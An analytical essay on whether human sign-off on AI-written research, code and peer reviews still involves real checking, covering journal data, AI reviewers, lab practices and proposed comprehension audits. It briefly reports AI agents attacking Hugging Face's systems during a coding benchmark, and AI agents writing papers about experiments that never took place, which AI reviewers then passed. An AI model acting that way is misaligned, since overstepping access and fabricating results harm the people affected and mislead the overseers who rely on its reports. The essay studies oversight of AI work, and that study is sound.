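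Training reviewers helped briefly. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues gave some reviewers a workshop and others a self-study package. Both groups then found more major errors than untrained reviewers, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later, according to ASAPbio, a group that works on reforming scientific publishing. Trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often, without spending longer on each paper. The test included no sound papers, so the extra rejections could reflect better judgement or just greater strictness.

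These reviewers were experts doing their normal job, so they are a better baseline for reviewing AI-produced papers than students watching gauges. They also had an ordinary number of papers to read.

### Submissions to a management journal

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened at the management journal *Organization Science* as submissions grew. As members of the journal's AI task force, the researchers had access to 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. They scored each abstract with Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

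Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and papers with AI writing accounted for nearly all of the increase. The 42% may be an underestimate, because the earlier of the two periods compared runs to November 2023 and so includes a year of ChatGPT.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Rejected overall | Invited to revise |
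|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 84.6% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 79.4% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 87.7% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Papers with little or no AI writing were invited to revise at nearly four times the rate of the most heavily AI-written papers. The overall rejection rates look similar, but they are harder to interpret because about 10% of the most heavily AI-written papers had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, compared with 3.5% of those with the least AI writing. Many of these papers were probably still under review.

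The editors rejected papers with higher AI scores more often, which is evidence against simple deference to AI. They probably didn't know which papers AI had written, and fluent text didn't lead them to let weak papers through. Awkward prose doesn't fully explain the rejections, because the pattern held among papers with similar readability scores.

The study by Gartenberg and colleagues can't show how well editors detect flaws, because nobody established which papers were sound. When the researchers compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on decisions. Authors who rely heavily on AI may submit weaker papers for other reasons, such as inexperience or pressure to publish.

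The journal also kept up by adding people, going from 6 deputy editors to 11 and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. At He and colleagues' software company, by contrast, output grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. The journal's solution depends on volunteers, and some deputy editors were handling more than 250 manuscripts a year, or about one every working day.

A rejected paper can still be published elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues found that 1.9% of the most heavily AI-written papers they rejected had appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with the least AI-written text. The first figure represents only about eight papers, so the difference may not mean much. But an author can keep submitting a flawed paper, and if each journal has a 10% chance of accepting it, five attempts give it a 41% chance of publication.

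More than 30% of recent reviews contained some AI writing. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's usual habits, and found that those with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. An editor who relied on them would learn less about the data, where many serious errors occur.

AI use in the reviews had no clear effect on whether the editor rejected the paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors were probably ignoring the AI-written reviews or relying more on the human ones. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that fully AI-written reviews lowered the rejection rate by about nine percentage points or raised it by about 15. Editors could also have followed AI-written reviews that recommended what a human reviewer would have.

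### Growth at AI conferences

AI conferences have grown faster. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. The committee overseeing their review tripled to 28,000 people, so the number of submissions per member fell by about a third. In the worked model, this lighter load would improve review if the new members were as skilled as the old ones. But to triple in a year, the committee probably had to recruit many people with less experience.

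At NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, submissions rose by 75% from 2023 to 2025. Gartenberg and colleagues say the growth overwhelmed its reviewers and led to the acceptance of AI-generated research. An invented reference in an accepted paper would be one sign of weak checking, because anyone can look up a reference in a minute or two. It would show that the reviewers either didn't look up that reference or didn't act on what they found, but they might still have checked the experiments.

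Reviewers use AI too. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analysed 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. A detector had classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. Most papers had about four reviews, so if AI reviews were spread at random, only about 40 papers would have had all their reviews classified as AI-generated. The real number could be higher if AI use was concentrated in certain subjects.

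Human scores predicted the conference's decisions better than AI scores did. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71% of the time. The people making the decisions could see the scores and may have given the human ones more weight, so this doesn't show that the human reviewers were better at finding flaws.

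### What AI-text detectors can't show

These percentages depend on detection software that can make mistakes. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts. At a rate of one in 1,000, a detector would wrongly flag about 60 of 60,000 human reviews. Those errors would hardly change an estimate of 21%, but a conference that punished reviewers based on the flags could wrongly punish about 60 people.

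Editing makes detection harder. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to help outline and phrase their own article, then revised it extensively, and Pangram gave it a score of only 8.8%. Pangram also can't detect AI use in coding or background research, so it could miss an experiment that an AI agent ran and nobody checked if a scientist wrote every word of the paper.

A detector also doesn't measure how carefully a reviewer read the paper. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, points out that a reviewer whose report looks AI-written can claim to have used AI only to polish a draft. Some of these claims will be true. A reviewer may spend a day reading carefully and then have AI polish the report, or may glance at the abstract and write the report unaided. The text is only indirect evidence of checking, as it is with comments on pull requests.

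The organisers of ICML 2026, another AI conference, used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. According to Baumann and colleagues, the organisers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers, apparently as a penalty for reviewers who were also authors. A watermark gives more direct evidence that someone put the paper into an AI system, but it doesn't show what else the reviewer did.

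### The dispute over AI reviewers

If AI reviews are better than human ones, an editor who follows them may make better decisions. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with 134 expert reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before journal submission. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the expert reviews they received as high or very high quality.

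King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review each paper twice, once with the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with specially written instructions and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged which reviews were better, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated better than the human reviews on every criterion. They had no invented sources, and incorrect claims were about a third as common as in the human reviews.

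Li objects to both the AI judges and the human editors. He argues that AI systems think alike, so one may prefer another's review for reasons an expert wouldn't share. The editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they may have been unable to tell whether a criticism was scientifically important.

Baumann and colleagues, whose paper was published months before King and Worthington's, provide evidence for the first objection. They had AI systems review 60 papers from ICLR. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI reviews also resembled each other more than human reviews did, even across different papers.

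Agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because two accurate reviewers should agree about most papers. The weak correlation with human scores could also come partly from inconsistency among the humans. The result of Baumann and colleagues' second experiment is harder to explain in these ways. They gave a language model each paper with its AI review and had the model rewrite the paper without new research. AI reviewers then scored the papers 0.45 points higher on average, so their scores depend partly on presentation.

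King and Worthington anticipated some of these problems. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether GPT-5.5 simply preferred that style, and they checked the reviews' claims against the papers. These precautions address style and factual errors, but they don't show whether Claude and GPT-5.5 tend to rate the same criticisms as important.

Authors and other scientists have read the papers more closely, and their verdicts on AI reviews are mixed. Li cites a 2026 study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors preferred human reviews except for clarity and politeness. AAAI's 2026 conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. In a survey, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria but thought they were more likely to contain technical errors and overemphasise minor issues. Scientists in a Carnegie Mellon University project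 judged each criticism separately, and GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

Authors aren't neutral judges of reviews either, and Li accepts that they may prefer one that asks less of them. He is mainly concerned about journals that require a reply to every comment, where an AI's long list of small objections could take up time without addressing the central problem. He argues that nobody has tested AI reviews under those conditions.

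The most important limitation for sign-off is that rapidPeer is meant to help improve a draft, not to decide whether to publish it. A review can contain ten useful suggestions and still miss the error that makes the conclusion false. King and Worthington's result is good evidence that AI can write helpful reviews, but much weaker evidence that an AI's recommendation to accept means the paper is sound.

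AI reviewers have done badly in some tests of whether they can decide which papers to accept. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 conference on language processing. Four of the models accepted nearly all of them, so they must have rejected weak papers almost as rarely as strong ones. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than 25% of its submissions, but that is a fair comparison only if the 137 papers were typical of those submissions. The models also had no target acceptance rate, and newer models may be stricter.

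Some AI reviewers are much stricter than others. *Research Analysis* compared the scores that three of them gave to 315 papers from Agents4Science, a conference for AI-written research. Their average scores on a six-point scale were 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2, and the highest and lowest scores differed by at least three points for 49% of papers. The reviewers may still assess papers in similar ways and differ only in how good a paper must be to get a given score. An editor who replaced one AI reviewer with another could therefore change the acceptance rate without catching more errors.

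### Planted errors and AI reviewers

Researchers can plant errors in a paper and count how many a reviewer finds, which avoids the question of who should judge the review. Li cites a 2026 preprint in which Brian and colleagues planted errors in clinical trial reports and compared how many of them different reviewers found. He agrees that AI is good at spotting errors, but says the task has little in common with normal review in the life sciences, where a reviewer also has to judge whether the work matters.

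That objection is weaker when the question is whether approval means anything. A reviewer who misses a serious error can't factor it into a decision, however well they judge importance. Human reviewers in the *BMJ* results caught only about three of nine major errors, which is also a low standard for AI to beat.

A journal would need to know which errors its AI reviewer misses as well as how many it finds, because an average score could hide large gaps. *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026) found that language models varied considerably in how well they detected errors, and that each did better with some types of error and some sections of a paper than with others. Errors spread across a paper were easier to expose when the system kept a record of the whole document. For example, a methods section may describe 200 patients while a later table includes only 170, and neither number looks wrong by itself.

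An AI reviewer may also notice a problem and recommend acceptance anyway. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites the BadScientist experiment, in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place. AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. An editor who reads only the score would miss the warning.

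### When AI reviews an AI-written paper

When an agent writes a paper and another AI system reviews it, the scientist's and the editor's approvals can both become formalities. The scientist signs the manuscript without checking the experiment, perhaps expecting peer review to catch any mistakes. The editor then accepts the paper because the AI review is favourable, and assumes the scientist has checked the work. The journal has two human approvals on record, but the AI review may be the only check the paper received.

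The first level depends on whether authors understand what their agents did. In WashU's *Analysis reveals AI’s impact on research, journals*, Lamar Pierce, the editor-in-chief of *Organization Science*, worries that people who use AI coding tools won't understand the resulting work. At the second level, an editor could read the AI review closely and still add little, because the review is a summary of someone else's judgement. To have good reason to disagree with it, the editor would have to look at the paper and probably the data.

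The AI review would still be valuable if it caught errors that the author's agent had missed. Suppose 100 papers each have one serious flaw, and an AI model can detect 70 of the flaws. Authors run the model on their drafts and fix everything it finds, so the journal receives 30 flawed papers. If the journal uses the same model, and the model always overlooks the same flaws, the review will catch none of the 30, and its rejection difference on these papers will be zero.

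The same model would still catch about 70% of newly planted errors in a test, so the journal could believe it had a good reviewer. An equally skilled reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the model's would catch about 21 of the 30 remaining flaws. In this example, the authors' use of AI improved the literature by removing 70 flaws, but the journal's repeat of the same check catches no more.

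A writer and a reviewer are most likely to make the same errors when they use the same model, but Eigner and colleagues warned that different models can also misread a claim in the same way. The overlap grows if authors revise a paper until an AI reviewer rates it favorably, as in Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment. Any model that sees only the manuscript is likely to miss flaws that the writing agent did not report in it, as Luo's auditor usually did.

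An AI reviewer's errors won't usually overlap completely with those of the AI that wrote the paper. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer found many of the same faults in AI-written papers as the human experts did. A model can also give different answers when it reads a paper twice or gets different instructions. Having the reviewing system repeat the analysis from the raw data would probably make its errors less dependent on the author's than having a second model read the same text.

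To measure how often its AI reviewers miss the same errors as authors' AI tools, a journal could plant errors in papers, run the tools that authors commonly use, and keep only the errors those tools miss. The share of these that the journal's AI reviewers catch would indicate the value of their approval better than their score on all the planted errors. Human reviewers should take the same test, since they may also overlook what the AI overlooks, especially if they read the AI's review first.

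*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* uses a mathematical model to explain why superficial review could persist even if everyone would prefer something better. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed to get accepted, while reviewers choose between careful and superficial review. Suppose that aiming for acceptance becomes the better choice for authors once more than 40% of reviews are superficial, and superficial review becomes the better choice for reviewers once more than half of authors aim for acceptance. Both shares will then rise if they start at 60% and fall if they start at 30%, because each group responds sensibly to the other.

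In this model, the same rules can lead to careful or superficial review depending on the starting point. A small permanent reward for careful reviewers may therefore achieve nothing, while a large temporary one could have a lasting effect if it brings both shares below their thresholds. The model doesn't include estimates of those thresholds for any real journal or conference.

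## Surveys and first-hand accounts from researchers

Review records show what reviewers decided, but usually not how well they understood the work. Researchers can ask reviewers directly, but people's accounts of their own checking are unreliable. In Mosier's simulator study, most pilots remembered evidence of an engine fire that the simulator had never shown them.

### How office workers describe their own effort

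In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 real tasks in total. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and how much effort different kinds of thinking had taken compared with doing the task without AI. They also rated their confidence in their own ability to do the task and in the AI's.

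People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking and less effort, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more of both. Participants also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to verifying it, fitting it into their work and overseeing the task.

If scientists behave the same way, they will think least about the parts of an agent's work they know least about. For example, a biologist who is unsure of their own statistical skills and impressed by the agent's has both attitudes that were associated with low effort.

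But less effort can be reasonable when someone trusts an AI with a simple task, such as putting a list in alphabetical order. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues didn't grade the finished work, so they can't say whether people who reported less effort let more errors through. Beck and colleagues knew which figures were wrong, and found that people with favourable views of AI caught fewer of the errors.

The participants also rated their confidence and their effort from memory in the same questionnaire. Someone who remembers a task as going smoothly may rate the AI highly and their own effort low, even if neither caused the other. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that some participants confused the ease of using AI with thinking less critically. A confident person who reports a lot of critical thinking may still have missed an error.

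### Anthropic's bottleneck

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic describes how it is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. According to Fortune (2026), Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Anthropic warns that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

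An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need a full working day to review eight times as much at the same pace. A laboratory facing that increase can hire more reviewers, make review easier, produce code more slowly or review less thoroughly. Review delays work only if the laboratory waits for it. At He and colleagues' software company, the longest delays shrank after the share of changes receiving substantive review fell. If a laboratory says that review no longer delays its work, outsiders should therefore ask what changed.

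Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI carries out. According to its post on these measurements, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and at least "collaborated" on more than 90%. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The categories come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. An AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

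Every task that Claude leads therefore has a human approver by definition, but the approver doesn't have to understand the work, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. A researcher who reruns the analysis from the raw data and one who reads only the last line of the agent's summary would both count. The 26% measures how much work depends on this kind of approval, but not how carefully reviewers check that work.

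### OpenAI's count of interventions

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to describing what supervisors do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That figure covers the previous six months, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Agents seldom did high-level planning.

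This means some of OpenAI's researchers must be paying attention, but people can intervene without understanding the work. Suppose two researchers each supervise ten tasks. One reads none of the code but restarts six jobs that crash. The other reads all of it, finds one faulty assumption and corrects it. Their intervention rates are 60% and 10%, but the second researcher is the better reviewer. Bodkin and colleagues similarly object that the rate doesn't distinguish people who understand the code from people who react to its output or failures.

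If an agent makes a subtle error and the researcher approves the result without reading it, the records will probably show a successful task with no intervention. A falling intervention rate could therefore mean that agents are getting better or that researchers are checking their work less.

The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and that the people OpenAI calls "researchers" include some in support roles. Many of the omitted tasks were probably hard to check, and it would be most useful to know what the supervisor did on those.

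Bodkin and colleagues suggest measures that better reflect whether people read the output. A laboratory could check its records of conversations with agents to see how often and for how long people inspected the output, how specific their instructions were, and whether they questioned the agent about its work. Bodkin and colleagues intend these measures to help auditors decide where to look, and accept that steady numbers wouldn't prove good understanding.

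### Staff who say they barely read the code

Some laboratory staff say they have largely stopped reading what the models write. Selsam, an OpenAI researcher and early developer of the proof checker Lean, writes in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of model-driven research. In a passage that Bodkin et al. quote, he says that colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world", and adds, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

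The remark about perception is more worrying. Researchers who skip the code can still check the experiment's log, but if they read only a model's summary of the log, they may have no independent evidence left.

Selsam's remark about code describes his own behaviour, which he is in a good position to know. His claim about other researchers is harder to assess because he gives no numbers and makes it while arguing that AI development is dangerous. Some of what he writes is more measured. He says AI has sped up coding dramatically, but that designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments still holds research back.

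An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon gives a second account. Bodkin and colleagues quote roon as saying that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, to read what the first one produced. Roon calls this a recent change and thinks that "even 1-1.5 generations ago people were reading the code". But this is a pseudonymous social media post, and roon doesn't specify which teams or kinds of code it covers.

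An unnamed Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The employee noticed the problem because something failed, and might have gone on approving work they couldn't explain if the code had kept running.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, describes a plan for people to read less code. In July 2026, he published a series of steps by which organisations adopt AI, and placed Anthropic on the third and "pushing toward 4". At the third step, automated systems review the code and people manage by exception, stepping in only when something seems to need them. At the fourth, AI starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once.

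Managing by exception saves people's attention for the cases that need it, but it relies on the automated reviewers to identify those cases. If they miss a flaw, no one is alerted, and the person in charge may miss it too, an omission error that the students in Skitka's experiment often made.

Outside investigators can also lack the time to read all the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes outside investigators who found so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". Their disclosure lets readers discount the findings accordingly, but researchers who sign a paper seldom include a similar statement.

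### Accounts on the other side

It is harder to find laboratory staff who say clearly that they still read everything. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closest, having told MIT Technology Review that he was "very pedantic" about his code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he had avoided even autocomplete a year earlier. He now lets AI run experiments over a weekend that would once have taken him a week to code, but he wouldn't let it design a whole complex system.

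Pachocki keeps control over the design, one of the decisions a supervisor most needs to get right, but he doesn't say whether he reads the code that comes back. In the same interview, Hvylya reports, he said that "nobody really edits code all the time anymore" and that people now manage groups of agents. His remark is only about editing, and someone can stop editing code and still read it.

In *Astra for Coding*, Ronacher (2026), a software developer outside the laboratories, describes asking Astra, an AI agent, to build a version of the programming language Python with some new features. He let it organise the work itself, and it ran for 35 hours and used around four billion tokens. He then studied some of the code and concluded that the run had "delivered absolutely nothing of value".

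Nobody could have read all four billion tokens, which would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years, at 20,000 tokens an hour. Much of that was probably text the model processed repeatedly, so the code itself would be far shorter, but Ronacher still had to choose what to look at. He also had less reason than a laboratory's staff to hope the work was good, because no deadline or publication depended on it.

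Other developers think line-by-line reading is the wrong standard. In *Joy & Curiosity #98*, Ball argues against having two people review every line of the pull requests that the newest models open. He says code review was never as good as its defenders suggest, because reviewers missed bugs and wasted time on trivia. The older code review studies partly support him. He also quotes Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, who worries about losing the shared knowledge that review provides, but asks why teams wait until review to build it. A scientist could likewise learn more by working through an experiment's design before it runs than by reading 2,000 lines of code afterwards.

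These accounts show that some experienced people at leading laboratories approve or use code they haven't read. Such admissions are probably more believable than claims to read carefully, because they make the speaker look worse. But a few admissions can't show whether 10% of staff do this or 90%. People who read every line have little reason to post about it, and people who are alarmed or excited by AI have more reason to describe dramatic changes.

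### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues want to replace this kind of testimony with a test called a comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent experts, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change in how the laboratory trains a model, and it counts as one contribution even if hundreds of agents produced it.

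Auditors first study the contribution without telling the people who made it, then call them at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must also say when an answer depends on something they learned after approving the work.

At least one person has to give an adequate answer about each important aspect of the work. The standard is strictest for the design, the code's behaviour and the process that led to the result. Contributors also need to know the findings and any anomalies well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can.

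An auditor could ask the person who approved T10 what the experiment found and whether anything looked odd. Someone who had read the log would mention that all eight results were zero, while someone who had read only the manuscript might describe the method fluently but be unable to answer this question. In one of Bodkin and colleagues' fictional examples, which an AI model drafted, a team similarly answers general questions about the design well and reveals its lack of understanding only when the auditors follow up.

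If a contribution fails, the laboratory must pause any release that depends on it until the people responsible can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw earlier releases.

A team could pass the audit with unsound work, for example by clearly explaining a badly chosen control, because the proposed grading rules treat errors of scientific judgement separately. A laboratory would need both the audit, to test whether the approver was in a position to judge the work, and the rejection difference, to measure whether their judgements were good.

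### How many audits are enough

A laboratory couldn't audit everything, so Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it would take to reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n audits catch at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 25%, each audit has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that 17 in a row find nothing is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, so the chance that at least one finds a problem is just over 99%.

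| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter is a modest number for a large laboratory, but they would reveal less than the 99% figure implies. A single failure wouldn't show that the problem is widespread, because 17 audits would have a 58% chance of catching at least one even if only 5% of contributions would fail. If all 17 passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level.

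The calculation also treats the audits as independent. This is reasonable if the auditors choose at random from the laboratory's whole output, even when the failures are concentrated in a few teams. It is less reasonable if they save time by auditing several contributions from each team. In the extreme case, where the 17 audits cover three randomly chosen teams and each team's contributions all pass or all fail, the chance of catching a failure drops from 99% to about 58%.

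The 25% is the share of work that would fail an audit, which could be smaller than the share nobody understands. If auditors exposed only 60% of the gaps, a laboratory where nobody understood a quarter of the work would need 29 audits for the same 99% chance.

### Objections to the audits

Contributors might study the work hurriedly once they hear about the meeting, or rehearse answers written by an AI. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and written records from the time of approval to catch either tactic. These checks should work better for a large system than for a small experiment, which a capable researcher could learn in an evening. In that case, though, someone at the laboratory would at least understand the experiment, even if the original approval had been a formality.

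Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. An internal auditor can face pressure before a release, and an external one may depend on the laboratory for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits by outsiders whom the laboratory doesn't choose. They admit that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and that auditors have few other clients because there are so few leading laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

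A failed audit could also turn a junior researcher into a scapegoat, an example of what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Bodkin and colleagues would bar failed audits from affecting performance reviews and put an executive in charge of fixing the problem. These rules offer formal protection, but colleagues would still know whose contribution had delayed the release, and a manager might hold it against the researcher.

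A more basic objection is that AI reviewers could make human understanding unnecessary. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review is adequate alone, so people should stay responsible until someone does. The reply is persuasive for research that could make AI systems more dangerous, where a missed error may do serious harm. It is weaker for routine code with good tests, which Ball seems to have in mind.

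Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to check more carefully when they know an audit might follow, although experiments on accountability have had mixed results. An unannounced oral examination is a stronger incentive than a general reminder of responsibility, but nobody has reported trying one on AI-produced research.

The pilot Bodkin and colleagues propose would involve 22 audits over about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and the pilot would count as a success only if they agreed at least 90% of the time. But agreement doesn't show that the grades are right. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the auditors found no gaps in the staff's understanding, the staff might understand their work well or the audit might be unable to detect the gaps.

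A laboratory could distinguish between these explanations with a test similar to seeding errors. It could ask a few volunteers to defend work they knew only from an AI's summary, without telling the auditors who they were. If those volunteers passed as often as everyone else, the audit would be no more reliable than the approvals it was meant to check.
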